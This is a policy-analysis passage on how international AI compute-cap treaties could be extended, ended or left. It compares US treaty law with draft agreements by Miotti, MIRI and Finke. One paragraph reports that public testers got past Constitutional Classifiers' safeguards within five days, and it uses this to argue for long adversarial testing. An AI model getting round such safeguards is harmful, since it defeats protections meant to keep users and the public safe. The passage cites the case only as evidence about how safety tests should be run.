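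A state can usually end provisional application by notifying the others that it does not intend to join the treaty, so a provisionally applied treaty is easier to leave than most. An American president could provisionally accept only those limits that existing law or the Constitution already allowed, so the 1961 law on armaments would still apply. Provisional application is best suited to covering a gap of a few months while legislatures consider an amendment.

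A treaty can also let its parties adjust technical details without ratifying each change. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, goes further than most. Its parties can tighten the limits and timetables for chemicals already on its lists. They must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries binds every party. The US Senate approved this arrangement by 83 votes to 0 in 1988.

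Adding a new group of chemicals requires an amendment. In 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali to phase down a family of refrigerants that the protocol had not covered, and the United States could not join that amendment until the Senate consented in 2022. This suggests a fairly clear rule that the parties can adjust limits on what the legislature has already agreed to regulate but need its approval to regulate anything new.

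Other treaties allow smaller changes. The INF Treaty created a commission that could revise inspection procedures, and amendments to an international convention on safety at sea take effect automatically unless enough parties object. According to the 2001 study for the Senate, the Senate has presumably consented in advance to such changes by approving treaties that provide for them. But in 1980 the Foreign Relations Committee wrote about a marine pollution convention that it would accept automatic amendment only case by case and "only with respect to technical provisions". The committee also expected to be told about each amendment before the change took effect.

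The Senate was stricter with New START. It required the president to consult the committee's leaders at least 15 days before the treaty's commission considered certain proposals, so that they could discuss whether a proposal was an amendment. It also insisted that any new limits on missile defense require its consent, even if the commission had agreed to them.

Senators would probably view an AI agreement the same way. They would treat a change in how inspectors count chips as an adjustment, but not the extension of a compute cap to robots. The cap is harder to classify because it is both a technical number and the agreement's central obligation. The Montreal Protocol shows that the Senate will accept adjustable limits on such an obligation if the treaty text provides for them from the start. Senators may still want adjustments confined to a set range, so that the parties cannot cut the permitted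 computing power to a hundredth of its original level without the Senate's consent.

If the parties learn during a trial period that some of the numbers are wrong, correcting them by amendment would require ratification. An adjustment procedure lets them correct the numbers at the same meeting that extends the agreement.

Adjustments that bind a state internationally do not automatically become domestic law. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington held that American judges could not enforce as law a decision by the Montreal Protocol's parties about exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide. The court reasoned partly that letting an international body make federal law would raise serious constitutional problems. The case concerned exemptions rather than the protocol's formal adjustments, but the same concern applies to an AI agreement. Congress would need to authorize a regulator to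 update American rules when the parties changed a limit.

### Leaving without the legislature

The Constitution requires the Senate's consent to make a treaty, which can take 67 votes, but does not mention how to end one. In practice, presidents end treaties alone, as they did with the ABM and INF treaties. An AI agreement made permanent without a new Senate vote would still be easy for a president to abandon.

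The Supreme Court had a chance to rule on this in 1979. President Carter had given a year's notice to end the defense treaty with Taiwan as part of recognizing the government in Beijing. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, and a district judge held that Carter needed the approval of either two thirds of the Senate or a majority of both houses. An appeals court reversed this. In *Goldwater v. Carter* the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed, but no single reason won a majority:

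- Four justices thought the dispute was a political question that the elected branches should settle themselves.
- Justice Lewis Powell thought it was too early to decide, because Congress had not formally opposed the president.
- Justice William Brennan would have upheld Carter's action because it followed from his power to recognize foreign governments.

The treaty ended on schedule. When 32 members of the House sued over the ABM Treaty in 2002, a district court dismissed that case too. In Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026), Jean Galbraith describes the president's authority to withdraw unilaterally from a Senate-approved treaty as "not fully settled". That is a fair description of the law, but no court has yet stopped a president from doing so.

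Congress tried to delay a withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty with a December 2019 law that required the administration to notify it at least 120 days before giving notice to the other parties. The administration gave that notice in May 2020 without observing the waiting period. In September the Justice Department issued an opinion that the requirement was unconstitutional because it interfered with the president's power over treaties. The United States left the treaty, and no court ruled on the dispute.

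The law on NATO is much stronger. Since December 2023, a president may not suspend, terminate or withdraw from the North Atlantic Treaty, or spend federal money on doing so, without the consent of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. The law creates the kind of open conflict between the branches that Powell found missing in 1979. A court might still refuse to hear the case, and a president who agreed with the 2020 opinion could ignore the law. Even so, it makes leaving politically harder and gives allies, and officials who object, a statute to cite. Congress could pass a similar law for an AI agreement when it approved the rest of the package.

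The question came up again on 7 January 2026, when Trump ordered withdrawals from 66 international bodies and agreements. Galbraith points out that most of them are informal groups or parts of the United Nations, not treaties. The most important exception is the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which the United States joined in 1992 with the Senate's consent. The International Bar Association's *Trump administration withdraws from dozens of international organisations in unprecedented move* quotes a lawyer who called leaving such a treaty by memorandum "a very interesting" legal question.

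Galbraith also argues that a later president could rejoin the climate convention by relying on the Senate's 1992 resolution, which nobody has repealed. If she is right, a single Senate approval could cover rejoining a treaty as well as extending it. No president has tried this, and senators would surely protest. For an AI agreement, the Senate could settle the question by stating in its original resolution whether its consent survives a withdrawal.

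### Is it undemocratic to avoid a second vote?

An opponent of an AI agreement could fairly complain that a temporary treaty with an extension clause is a way to get a permanent treaty past a legislature that would have rejected one. Senators might accept a ten-year cap as an experiment, then find in year ten that diplomats have made it permanent. By then, most of the senators who voted on it may be gone. Only about ten senators in 1995 had been in the Senate in 1969 to vote on the NPT.

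One reply is that the first vote covered the extension, because the NPT text that senators approved included indefinite extension as an option. Legislatures also routinely bind their successors. A permanent treaty or an ordinary statute stays in force long after the legislators who approved it leave office, without each new Congress having to approve it again.

The comparison with statutes is imperfect because a new Congress can repeal a statute. Congress can pass a law that overrides a treaty inside the United States, but the international obligation remains, and Congress cannot easily make a president give notice of withdrawal. Making a treaty permanent therefore shifts some power from Congress to the president, who can decide whether to stay in the treaty. The president's ability to withdraw without Congress weakens the claim that permanence locks the country in, but it does not give legislators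 a say in the decision.

The strength of the reply depends on what legislators knew. It is strong for the New START extension, because the clause was short and clear, and the Senate had addressed it and asked only to be consulted. It is reasonably strong for the NPT. It does not work for the SALT I statements, because Congress had approved five years and no extension. Carter argued correctly that the statements bound nobody, but they shaped American forces for years. Critics of the proposal to keep New START's limits informally in 2026 likewise worried that it could "create a political dynamic in which recurring renewals become expected".

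Relying on the first vote also has a practical drawback, because cautious senators, like cautious negotiators, will judge the agreement from the start as if it were permanent. Hiding the clause's effect might win a few votes but would make the later extension look like a trick, which is a bad basis for limits meant to last for decades.

A compromise would be to let the legislature object without requiring it to approve, as Britain does. The government would announce and explain a planned extension a year ahead, and the extension would go ahead unless legislators voted against it. In the United States, an objection would probably have to be passed as an ordinary law, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot use a vote of one house to cancel executive action taken under a statute. The president could veto that law, and Congress would then need two thirds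 of both houses, or 67 senators and 290 representatives, to override the veto. This would be a much weaker safeguard than the Senate's vote on a new treaty, which 34 senators can block.

The Senate might instead make its consent conditional on a later vote in which a simple majority could stop the United States from agreeing to the extension. *Chadha* concerned statutes, so its rule against legislative vetoes may not apply to a condition on a treaty. The later vote would give senators a say in the extension without requiring 67 votes again. It would also let 51 senators end American participation in a treaty that was working, a risk that supporters of a permanent agreement may reasonably decline to take.

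## What draft AI agreements say about duration and exit

Finke (2026) observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the way an agreement to limit AI would weaken or end "has received little attention", because drafters have naturally started with the limits. A few proposals do have final clauses, which share a ground for withdrawal but differ on almost everything else.

Two of the proposals are full texts with numbered articles. The shorter is the treaty in Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). The longer is the agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that wants to stop the race to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues published a conference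 version in July 2026. Finke recommends terms but does not draft articles.

| | Miotti, 2023 | Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Finke, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | No end date | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two more |
| Ground for leaving | Extraordinary events | Extraordinary events | Extraordinary events |
| Notice | 6 months | 12 months | 4 months |
| Duties on leaving | A statement of the events | Give up or disable AI chips and chip-making equipment | None specified |
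| Who can relax the limits | An agency that the parties have yet to create | The United States and China together | The parties, on conditions that a new organization proposes |

All three drafts borrow the supreme-interests clause from the nuclear treaties. Miotti's version, like the NPT's, requires a departing state to describe the extraordinary events in its notice. Scher and colleagues left it out, so a state could leave their agreement without telling the others why. That looks like an oversight, since their draft is much stricter about everything else.

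### A halt with no end date

The MIRI draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. That is about a third of what it took to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025. Runs above 10²² operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Owners of more than 16 H100s, the Nvidia chip the draft uses as its standard measure, must move them to monitored facilities. The draft also restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer.

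An Executive Council governs the agreement by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China. Article XV gives the agreement "unlimited duration", mainly because nobody knows how long it will take to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably do what people want. Scher and colleagues also point out that many treaties have no expiry date. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but it might also be too short. Under an agreement built for a long halt, leaders can still end the halt early if they come to think a shorter one is enough.

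This is a good argument as long as the leaders agree. Under the consensus rule, either Council member can keep the halt going. If China decided in year eight that development had become safe and the United States did not, the halt would continue, and China's only lawful way out would be to withdraw. Japan and Norway have had a similar complaint about the whaling moratorium.

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions:

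- alignment researchers have solved problems successfully for years;
- experts agree that the methods for aligning a superintelligence work;
- strong controls exist on misuse and proliferation;
- a cautious, globally monitored project is ready to carry out the development.

Leaders might add other conditions, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment. But the conditions are in the report that accompanies the draft, not in the article on duration. Meeting all of them would have no legal effect until the Council acted.

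The draft's numerical thresholds are easier to change than its articles. A technical body proposes new thresholds, and either Council member can veto them. If delay would endanger security, the head of that body can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. The cap will probably need frequent cuts. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, the parties would have to lower the cap from 10²⁴ operations to about 4 × 10²¹ within five years to keep the same systems out of reach. The research restrictions should slow this trend, but if they fail, a single veto can block a cut to the cap even as the cap becomes steadily less useful.

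Amendments to the articles take effect once the Council agrees on them, so the United States and China could change the agreement for every member, including its duration, and no other state would have to ratify the change. This avoids a second ratification fight more completely than the NPT's clause did, but it requires far more of legislators, who would be approving in advance anything the two governments might later agree on. The US Senate has attached conditions to treaties that delegated much less. Other states would be invited to a review conference every three years but would have no vote on amendments, and states without a veto tend to insist on a right to leave.

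Scher and colleagues expect governments to adopt all this gradually. Their appendix, which MIRI's *Summary* condenses, describes one possible path. The United States and China would first make joint declarations, such as a promise not to be the first to use AI to attack power grids or hospitals. They would then notify each other of large training runs, negotiate limits while testing ways to verify them, and finally conclude the formal agreement. The early stages are voluntary, while the formal agreement is binding and permanent. The path therefore includes no temporary treaty, and legislatures would vote only once, on the most demanding version.

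### Leaving without the chips

A state that wants to leave the MIRI agreement must give 12 months' notice. During that year, it must cooperate with inspectors until they can certify that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. This includes sending its larger chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to a place the Council approves, or making them permanently inoperable.

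A state that withdraws can still face action by the remaining members. Article XII authorizes "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that any state, member or not, is trying to build a superintelligence. These include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. The drafters write that states that withdraw "forgo the right to AI infrastructure".

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they found no close precedent for these exit terms. The nearest in the NPT's history is the European Union's proposal to freeze the imported equipment of a state that leaves, which governments never adopted in that form. The MIRI draft also covers what the state has built itself. Scher and colleagues give two reasons for their terms. One withdrawal could restart the race if others followed, and North Korea's case suggests that the threat of sanctions after a withdrawal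 is not enough to prevent one. They considered stricter measures, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips, and regard the terms they chose as the minimum.

The draft lets a departing Council member obstruct decisions about its own departure. A member that gives notice remains a member for another year, and the draft does not suspend its veto. If the United States were leaving, nobody could approve a destination for its chips without American consent. The United States would still have to disable the chips, but it could obstruct every Council decision about whether it had done so. Adding a sentence that excludes a departing member from these decisions would fix this.

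The legal case for attacking a state that has left is also weak. A former member is no longer bound by any promise to accept an attack on its data centers without retaliating, and the United Nations Charter still protects it. The draft relies on the right of self-defense, which it says may require "pre-emptive actions", but the Charter refers to self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers have long disputed how far ahead of an attack the right extends.

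An earlier version, *Article XV* on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had the same exit terms, but a new international agency supervised the removal of the chips. In the later draft, the United States and China would supervise the removal when a smaller state leaves. That is probably more realistic about who would enforce the agreement, but it makes joining riskier for other states.

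One obvious objection is that no great power would sign such terms, because it would give up its lead, or its chance of catching up, with no way to recover either. In reply, one of the drafters has admitted to little confidence in the particular terms, which governments would negotiate heavily. The website's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* similarly says that its authors are "not well-versed in international law". The drafter also replied, more substantially, that the agreement presupposes leaders who already fear superintelligence. Members could then use chips to run existing AI systems, while states outside would get no chips and might face sabotage, so staying out or leaving would have little appeal.

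I think this reply, or something like it, works for most countries, since few can make advanced chips.

This argument is much less convincing for the United States and China. American firms design most of the world's AI chips, China is learning to make its own, and sabotaging either country's data centers would risk war between nuclear powers.

### A cap that an agency could lift

Miotti's 2023 draft treaty sets its cap at the same 10²⁴ operations. It would take effect sixty days after the second state ratified it. It has no end date, and the parties would meet at least once a year to review the cap.

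Article VI of the treaty allows a new international agency to lift the cap after acquiring "compelling evidence" that it can safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. But the treaty only obliges the parties to negotiate in good faith to create this agency, much as the NPT obliges its members to negotiate on disarmament. Until they succeeded, the only body available would be the yearly conference, and the text has no voting rule for it.

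Lifting the cap would also leave in place a separate paragraph of Article II, which bans human-level AI and superintelligence whatever computing power they need. The agency cannot lift that ban. If the agency found the compelling evidence it needs to lift the cap, developers could lawfully train larger systems, but not the systems that the evidence was about. The parties would need an amendment, and probably new ratifications, to permit those systems.

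Miotti now runs ControlAI, a campaign group whose plan, *A Narrow Path*, begins with national laws and institutions meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. The second phase adds international institutions that can survive rivalry between states, and the third develops the science needed to keep advanced AI under human control. The 20 years are how long the first phase aims to delay superintelligence, so they are closer to a planning target than to a treaty's fixed term.

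### Five years to write the conditions

Finke worries instead that governments will not enter an agreement unless they can see how it ends. He assumes that the NATO countries and China sign a compute cap, that some non-members could still develop advanced AI, and that no member can switch off another's chips. Members would then comply mainly to protect their reputations.

Finke recommends that the agreement end after five years. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The idea comes from the ozone treaties, in which states committed to research and cooperation in 1985 and agreed on binding limits two years later. Because AI moves much faster than ozone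 depletion, he would impose the limits from the start and postpone only the conditions for relaxing them.

This gives a great deal of power to any party that wants the limits to end. It can refuse every set of conditions for five years, refuse the extension, and be free of the limits without withdrawing. If it accepts the extension, it has to wait only two more years. Finke recognizes that developers who expect an agreement to lapse could spend its last years preparing, but his proposal does not remove their incentive to do so.

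He bases his advice partly on a survey of earlier treaties, and some of the details are wrong. He gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but it is three. He places Japan's notice under the Washington Naval Treaty at the end of a 24-year period, but Japan gave it in 1934, twelve years after the treaty was signed. He also writes that the United Nations does not recognize North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT, but the treaty's members have left the status of that withdrawal open.

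Finke's misreading of the naval treaty affects his recommendation more. He says he would include no withdrawal clause at all if no outside state could develop frontier AI, and he cites the treaty's "relative success" in support. But one member's notice was enough to end that treaty for all five, so it is a poor precedent for an agreement with no withdrawal clause.

Finke's main finding is that none of the treaties he surveyed specifies conditions that would end it entirely. The US–Japan security treaty, which he did not include, comes close, since it can end once both governments think the United Nations can keep the peace in the area. In 66 years they have never declared that condition met. A treaty whose parties judge for themselves whether the end condition is met can easily become unlimited in duration. That may suit supporters of a long halt better than it suits governments that were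 promised an end.

### When would it be safe to relax the limits?

Finke scores seven ways of deciding when to relax or end the limits. He rates each condition on its accuracy, meaning how well it tracks the real level of risk, and its verifiability, meaning how easily everyone can tell that it has been met. He also considers how much freedom it leaves to states and whether earlier treaties have used it successfully.

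| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| An end date set in advance | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal by one state in an emergency | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
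| Conditions specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

The scores are one researcher's judgments and are not entirely consistent. For example, the table rates the precedent for having no condition as medium, while the text calls it low. The scores still show why choosing a condition is difficult. A date is easy to check but has no connection to whether AI has become safer. Progress in preparedness, which covers safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI, is the only condition that scores high on accuracy, but experts may disagree for years about whether there has been enough of it.

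Finke thinks states frightened enough to sign would care most about accuracy, then sovereignty, then verifiability, and least about precedent. This explains why he wants conditions based on preparedness but leaves the wording for later. He would not simply hand the decision to a council of experts, because governments might weigh the risks differently. One might worry mostly about unemployment and another about losing control of AI, and neither would want outsiders to decide.

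Companies and governments would also have strong reasons to manipulate any condition for relaxing the limits. If the condition were a period without serious AI incidents, someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident. If it were a global AI project that included a particular country, that country could refuse to join until it got concessions. Companies would concentrate on passing whatever test the agreement set, whether or not passing it made their systems safe.

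A test of an AI system's safeguards should run for a long time, with many independent attackers, before anything irreversible depends on it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes testers who spent about 3,000 hours trying to get past a system's safeguards, and none of them obtained harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If an agreement had relied on the first result, the parties would have relaxed the limits because of a safeguard that lasted less than a week against a larger crowd.

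### Four months or twelve

Finke's and MIRI's proposals have such different notice periods because they are meant to guard against different states. Finke is worried about a country outside the agreement that has just acquired enough chips to train a system at the limit and is starting to build a data center for them. He wants members to be free to respond before that country catches up. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data center is 12 months, but one frontier facility took only about four. Finke therefore recommends four months' notice, so that a member that gives notice when construction starts will be out of the agreement when construction ends. By his count, 28 percent of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied have notice periods of four months or less.

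The calculation leaves no time to notice the construction. If members discover the site after two months and one of them gives notice the same day, that member remains bound for two months after the outsider can begin training. Finke also warns that the notice period would need to change if construction became faster, or if smaller facilities were enough to reach the cap.

A facility much smaller than a gigawatt data center could exceed MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100 chips can perform 10²² operations in about a week. At that rate, an outsider with 1,000 chips, which would cost roughly $30 million, could reach the cap in less than two weeks, long before a four-month notice period ended. With a cap this low, keeping chips away from outsiders would protect members more than a fast exit would.

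The 12 months in the MIRI draft are meant to give the other members time to remove or disable a departing state's chips and check that it has not hidden any. By that reasoning, Finke's four months would let a leading AI developer return quickly to the race. Finke's concern is that law-abiding members would have to wait 12 months while an outsider overtook them.

A single agreement could deal with both dangers through two procedures. Ordinary withdrawal would take 12 months. If inspectors confirmed that an outsider was preparing a prohibited training run, the members could suspend the cap for everyone within weeks, by a vote that included both leading AI states. Members could then respond without leaving, and inspections would continue. An emergency suspension could itself restart the race, so it should allow only what the members need to match the outsider and expire unless they renew it.

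### What governments and companies have actually signed

Existing commitments are much weaker than any of these drafts. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, binds the states that ratify it and has no end date. Under Article 35, a party may leave at any time without giving a reason, and its departure takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. A withdrawal does the other members little harm, because the convention protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law and sets no limit on computing power. A government that left would not gain any military or technical advantage.

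The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments, so a company needs no exit clause to stop following them. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, which is a deadline for starting.

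Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign. Like the Accord, the call creates no treaty obligation, so a signatory can abandon it without notice.

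Both could serve as the voluntary first steps in MIRI's staged path, but they give negotiators no experience with the questions that make the drafts difficult, because nobody has yet promised to stop anything that a rival might continue.

### Permanence, a term or a condition

The strongest case for permanence is that a lapse might be impossible to reverse. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) argues that governments can monitor AI development now because it needs rare chips and data centers that use as much power as small cities. As algorithms and hardware improve, the resources required could shrink within a few years until monitoring becomes impossible. If a five-year agreement expired after that point, governments might be unable to enforce a new one.

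Others who also fear superintelligence want a managed slowdown. A July 2026 plan by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, Thomas Larsen and four others would spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Supporters of this approach doubt that any regime could hold for thirty years, since governments change and members may pull out. They also think safety researchers will learn more from studying increasingly capable systems under tight control than from waiting. If a strict halt collapsed after fifteen years in which little safety research had been possible, the world might have gained very little.

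This disagreement depends mostly on predictions about how long the agreement would survive and how much researchers could learn without more capable systems. Someone who expects a halt to last and alignment to be very hard should want no end date. Someone who expects the halt to break down within ten years should care more about the members using that time for productive research than about the duration clause.

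A condition appeals to people who think the calendar is the wrong measure, but it can be written either to start a halt in development or to end one. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty that allows development above a compute threshold under strict oversight, with audits of the models, their security and the companies' governance. Development would pause if AI safety institutes found the risks unacceptable (*New AI safety treaty paper out*). Under the MIRI draft, development stays halted until the Council is satisfied that it is safe. If the experts were evenly split, development would continue under the first treaty and remain banned under the second. Governments would probably accept the first treaty more readily, but its safety depends on the institutes recognizing the danger in time.

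None of these drafts copies the NPT's fixed term followed by a majority decision on extension that binds every member. MIRI's commentary on its draft mentions that the NPT's parties extended it indefinitely in 1995, but MIRI's agreement was to be unlimited from the start, so it had no use for a trial period. Finke comes closest, suggesting that the parties name a subset whose agreement would be enough to move to the next phase if unanimity proves too difficult. He does not say which parties these would be, whether their decision would bind the rest, or whether they could make the limits permanent.

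Turning his suggestion into an NPT-style clause would take only a few sentences, but persuading both camps to accept it would be harder. Supporters of a permanent halt might lose the vote on extension, and supporters of a short term would be signing an agreement that the other members could make permanent.

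## One AI compute cap under four duration clauses

The following example is invented. The United States, China and 18 other states agree to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system. They want to try the cap for ten years before deciding its future. Every version of their agreement lets a party leave on twelve months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. Only the clause on duration varies:

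1. Unlimited duration: "This Agreement shall be of unlimited duration. The Parties shall review it in its tenth year, and only the consent of all of them may end it."
2. Extension decision: "This Agreement shall remain in force for ten years. Before that term ends, a conference may decide, by a majority of all the Parties, that the Agreement shall continue indefinitely or for a further fixed period."
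3. Automatic renewal: "This Agreement shall remain in force for ten years and then continue for successive periods of five years. A Party that objects at least twelve months before a period ends shall cease to be bound when it ends."
4. New agreement: "This Agreement shall remain in force for ten years. Only a new agreement may prolong it, and only for the Parties that ratify it."

Under the second clause, the cap lapses if the conference makes no decision. The NPT did not specify what would happen in that case. The third clause lets a party that objects leave without the others, but treaties also use other rules for objections.

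### Four events

Each clause now has to deal with the same four events:

- Senate shortfall: fifteen governments, including Washington and Beijing, want the cap to become permanent, but the president cannot find 67 senators for a new treaty. The other five would prefer another fixed term but take no steps to leave.
- Objection: China wants the cap to end, and the other 19 parties want it to continue.
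- Missed deadline: all 20 want to continue, but a pandemic delays their meeting until after the ten years are up.
- Preparation: at the end of year eight, one party starts building data centers so that it can resume large training runs two years later. The other 19 want the cap to continue.

The table shows who remains bound after year ten and who must vote to bring that about.

| Clause | Senate shortfall | Objection | Missed deadline | Preparation |
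|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited duration | All 20; no vote | All 20, until China withdraws; no vote | All 20; no vote | All 20, until the party withdraws; no vote |
| Extension decision | All 20, permanently; 11 governments | All 20, until China withdraws; 11 governments | Nobody; a new agreement needs ratification | All 20, until the party withdraws; 11 governments |
| Automatic renewal | All 20, for five years; no vote | The other 19, for five years; no vote | All 20, for five years; no vote | 19 if the party objects in time, otherwise 20; no vote |
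| New agreement | States that ratify, so not the United States; their legislatures | At most 19; their legislatures, including 67 senators | Nobody; a new agreement needs ratification | States that ratify; their legislatures |

The lack of Senate votes matters only under the fourth clause, which requires a new agreement. The other fourteen states could still ratify one without the United States, but China would have little reason to do so. Under the extension clause, the president can vote for permanence at the conference, provided the Senate attached no condition to its original consent. Automatic renewal gives the fifteen governments less than they want, because the cap will come up for renewal again in year fifteen.

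Under the third clause, if China objects on the last permitted day, the United States has no time left to object too. It would have to stay for five more years or claim that China's departure is an extraordinary event. Giving every party another 60 days to respond to an objection would fix this flaw.

Under the second and fourth clauses, a missed deadline ends the cap even though everyone wants to keep it. After a lapse in a warhead treaty, governments can restore the old limits and inspectors can count again, but the effects of a lapse in a compute cap may be irreversible. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, and nobody knows how to prove to another state that every copy of a model is gone. If one party trained a dangerous system during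 a lapse of a few months, renewing the cap would not remove it.

One more sentence in the extension clause would prevent this: "If the conference has not decided by then, the Agreement shall continue until it does." Supporters of the cap could then keep it in force by never holding the conference, so the clause should also let any five parties convene the conference and let the conference end the agreement.

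The clauses also differ in how much warning the other parties get of the fourth event. Under unlimited duration or automatic renewal, the party must give a year's notice before withdrawing. It must also do so under the extension clause if the other parties outvote it. If the treaty needs a new agreement to continue, the party can let the ten years run out without saying anything and start training the next day.

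### Which majority should decide?

The extension clause above requires the support of 11 of the 20 parties, a simple majority of the membership, as in the NPT. Eleven of the 18 smaller states could therefore make the cap permanent against the wishes of both the United States and China. The alternative is to require a majority that includes both countries.

Under the simple-majority rule, suppose the conference votes at the end of year ten to extend the cap over China's objection. China gives notice the next day and is no longer bound at the end of year eleven. The vote has kept China under the cap for twelve more months and made it give a reason for leaving, which no court is likely to examine. Governments then argue about whether China's reasons are good enough instead of whether the cap should continue, with much the same governments on each side. The United States would probably give notice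 too.

If the majority must include both powers, China can block the extension, and the cap ends for everyone at the end of year ten. The drafters could add that the cap stays in force for twelve months after such a veto. It would then end for China on the same day under either rule. The remaining difference is that the simple-majority rule leaves 19 states legally bound, though I doubt the United States would stay among them for long.

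The simple majority still has an advantage, but only if an outvoted power would sometimes stay. Suppose each of the two powers has an 80 percent chance of wanting permanence, independently of the other, and the smaller states always supply eleven votes. The stricter rule then succeeds 64 percent of the time, when both powers want permanence. If both powers stay in half of the remaining cases, the simple majority keeps both under the cap 82 percent of the time.

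The simple majority could also deter a power from signing. If the chance that both powers sign is 50 percent under the stricter rule and below 39 percent under the simple majority, the stricter rule is more likely to produce a lasting cap. The numbers are made up, but I think the risk of losing a signature is the larger consideration for AI. Under the stricter rule, senators would also not need a reservation to protect the United States from being outvoted.

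The stricter rule's weakness is that either power can demand concessions for its vote. Two thresholds would limit this. A simple majority could extend the cap once, for two years, but making it permanent would require both powers' votes. If one power refused, the cap would then continue for two more years of talks instead of lapsing immediately, although that power could still withdraw during that time.

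The drafters must also decide who counts as a leading AI power. Barnett thinks a regime could plausibly be built around the United States and China, but warns that AI development may spread to more countries. A clause that names only those two could be out of date by year ten. A formula, such as any party with a tenth of all declared computing power, would adapt, but it would reward states for building data centers and might leave China out. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of findings from a research group that tracks AI, puts Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia at 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest data center, which is in Tennessee. Naming both countries and using the formula only to add others would be safer.

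### What an unchanged cap is worth after ten years

A fixed limit on training compute weakens as algorithms improve, whereas a limit of 1,550 deployed warheads was about as restrictive in 2026 as it had been in 2011.

The best-known recent figure is for the cost of using AI. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents. The cost falls at a rate of 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

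The 13-fold figure doesn't measure how fast a training cap loses its force, because the price of running a model also falls when chips get cheaper or sellers cut their margins, and neither changes how many operations it took to train. The trend also depends on which price one measures. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) finds that quality-adjusted prices fell by only about half each year over 2025 and 2026. The price per completed task stopped falling, because newer models generate much more text per task. The 13-fold figure is more relevant to what happens after a violation, since it suggests that a prohibited model, once trained, could soon become cheap to use.

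Estimates for training itself vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which the computing power needed for equal performance fell two- to sixfold a year. Barnett gives a range of three- to sixtyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds a median of about tenfold but calls its method "quite unreliable". Its individual estimates range from twofold to 400-fold.

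The next table shows the factor by which a fixed cap would in effect grow at these rates, measured by the methods available at signing.

| Computing power needed falls each year to | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A half | 4 | 32 | about 1,000 |
| A third | 9 | 243 | about 59,000 |
| A sixth | 36 | about 7,800 | about 60 million |
| A tenth | 100 | 100,000 | 10 billion |

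The last column is arithmetic, not a forecast, since nobody knows whether any of these rates could last a decade. A cap might itself slow these rates. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many measured efficiency gains may result from developers using more computing power, because some methods bring gains only at large scale. If so, stopping training runs from growing would also stop some of the progress that erodes the cap. But even at the slowest rate in the table, a cap made permanent in year ten would allow systems that would have required a thousand times the permitted computing power at signing.

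The limit on unmonitored chips weakens too. Scher and colleagues estimate that the 16 H100 chips an owner may keep unmonitored under their draft would need two years to reach the draft's training cap of 10²⁴ operations. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, then after five years those chips could train an equally capable system in three days. The parties would have to lower both the cap and the number of unmonitored chips allowed, but smaller clusters are much harder to find.

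### What a party may build while the cap lasts

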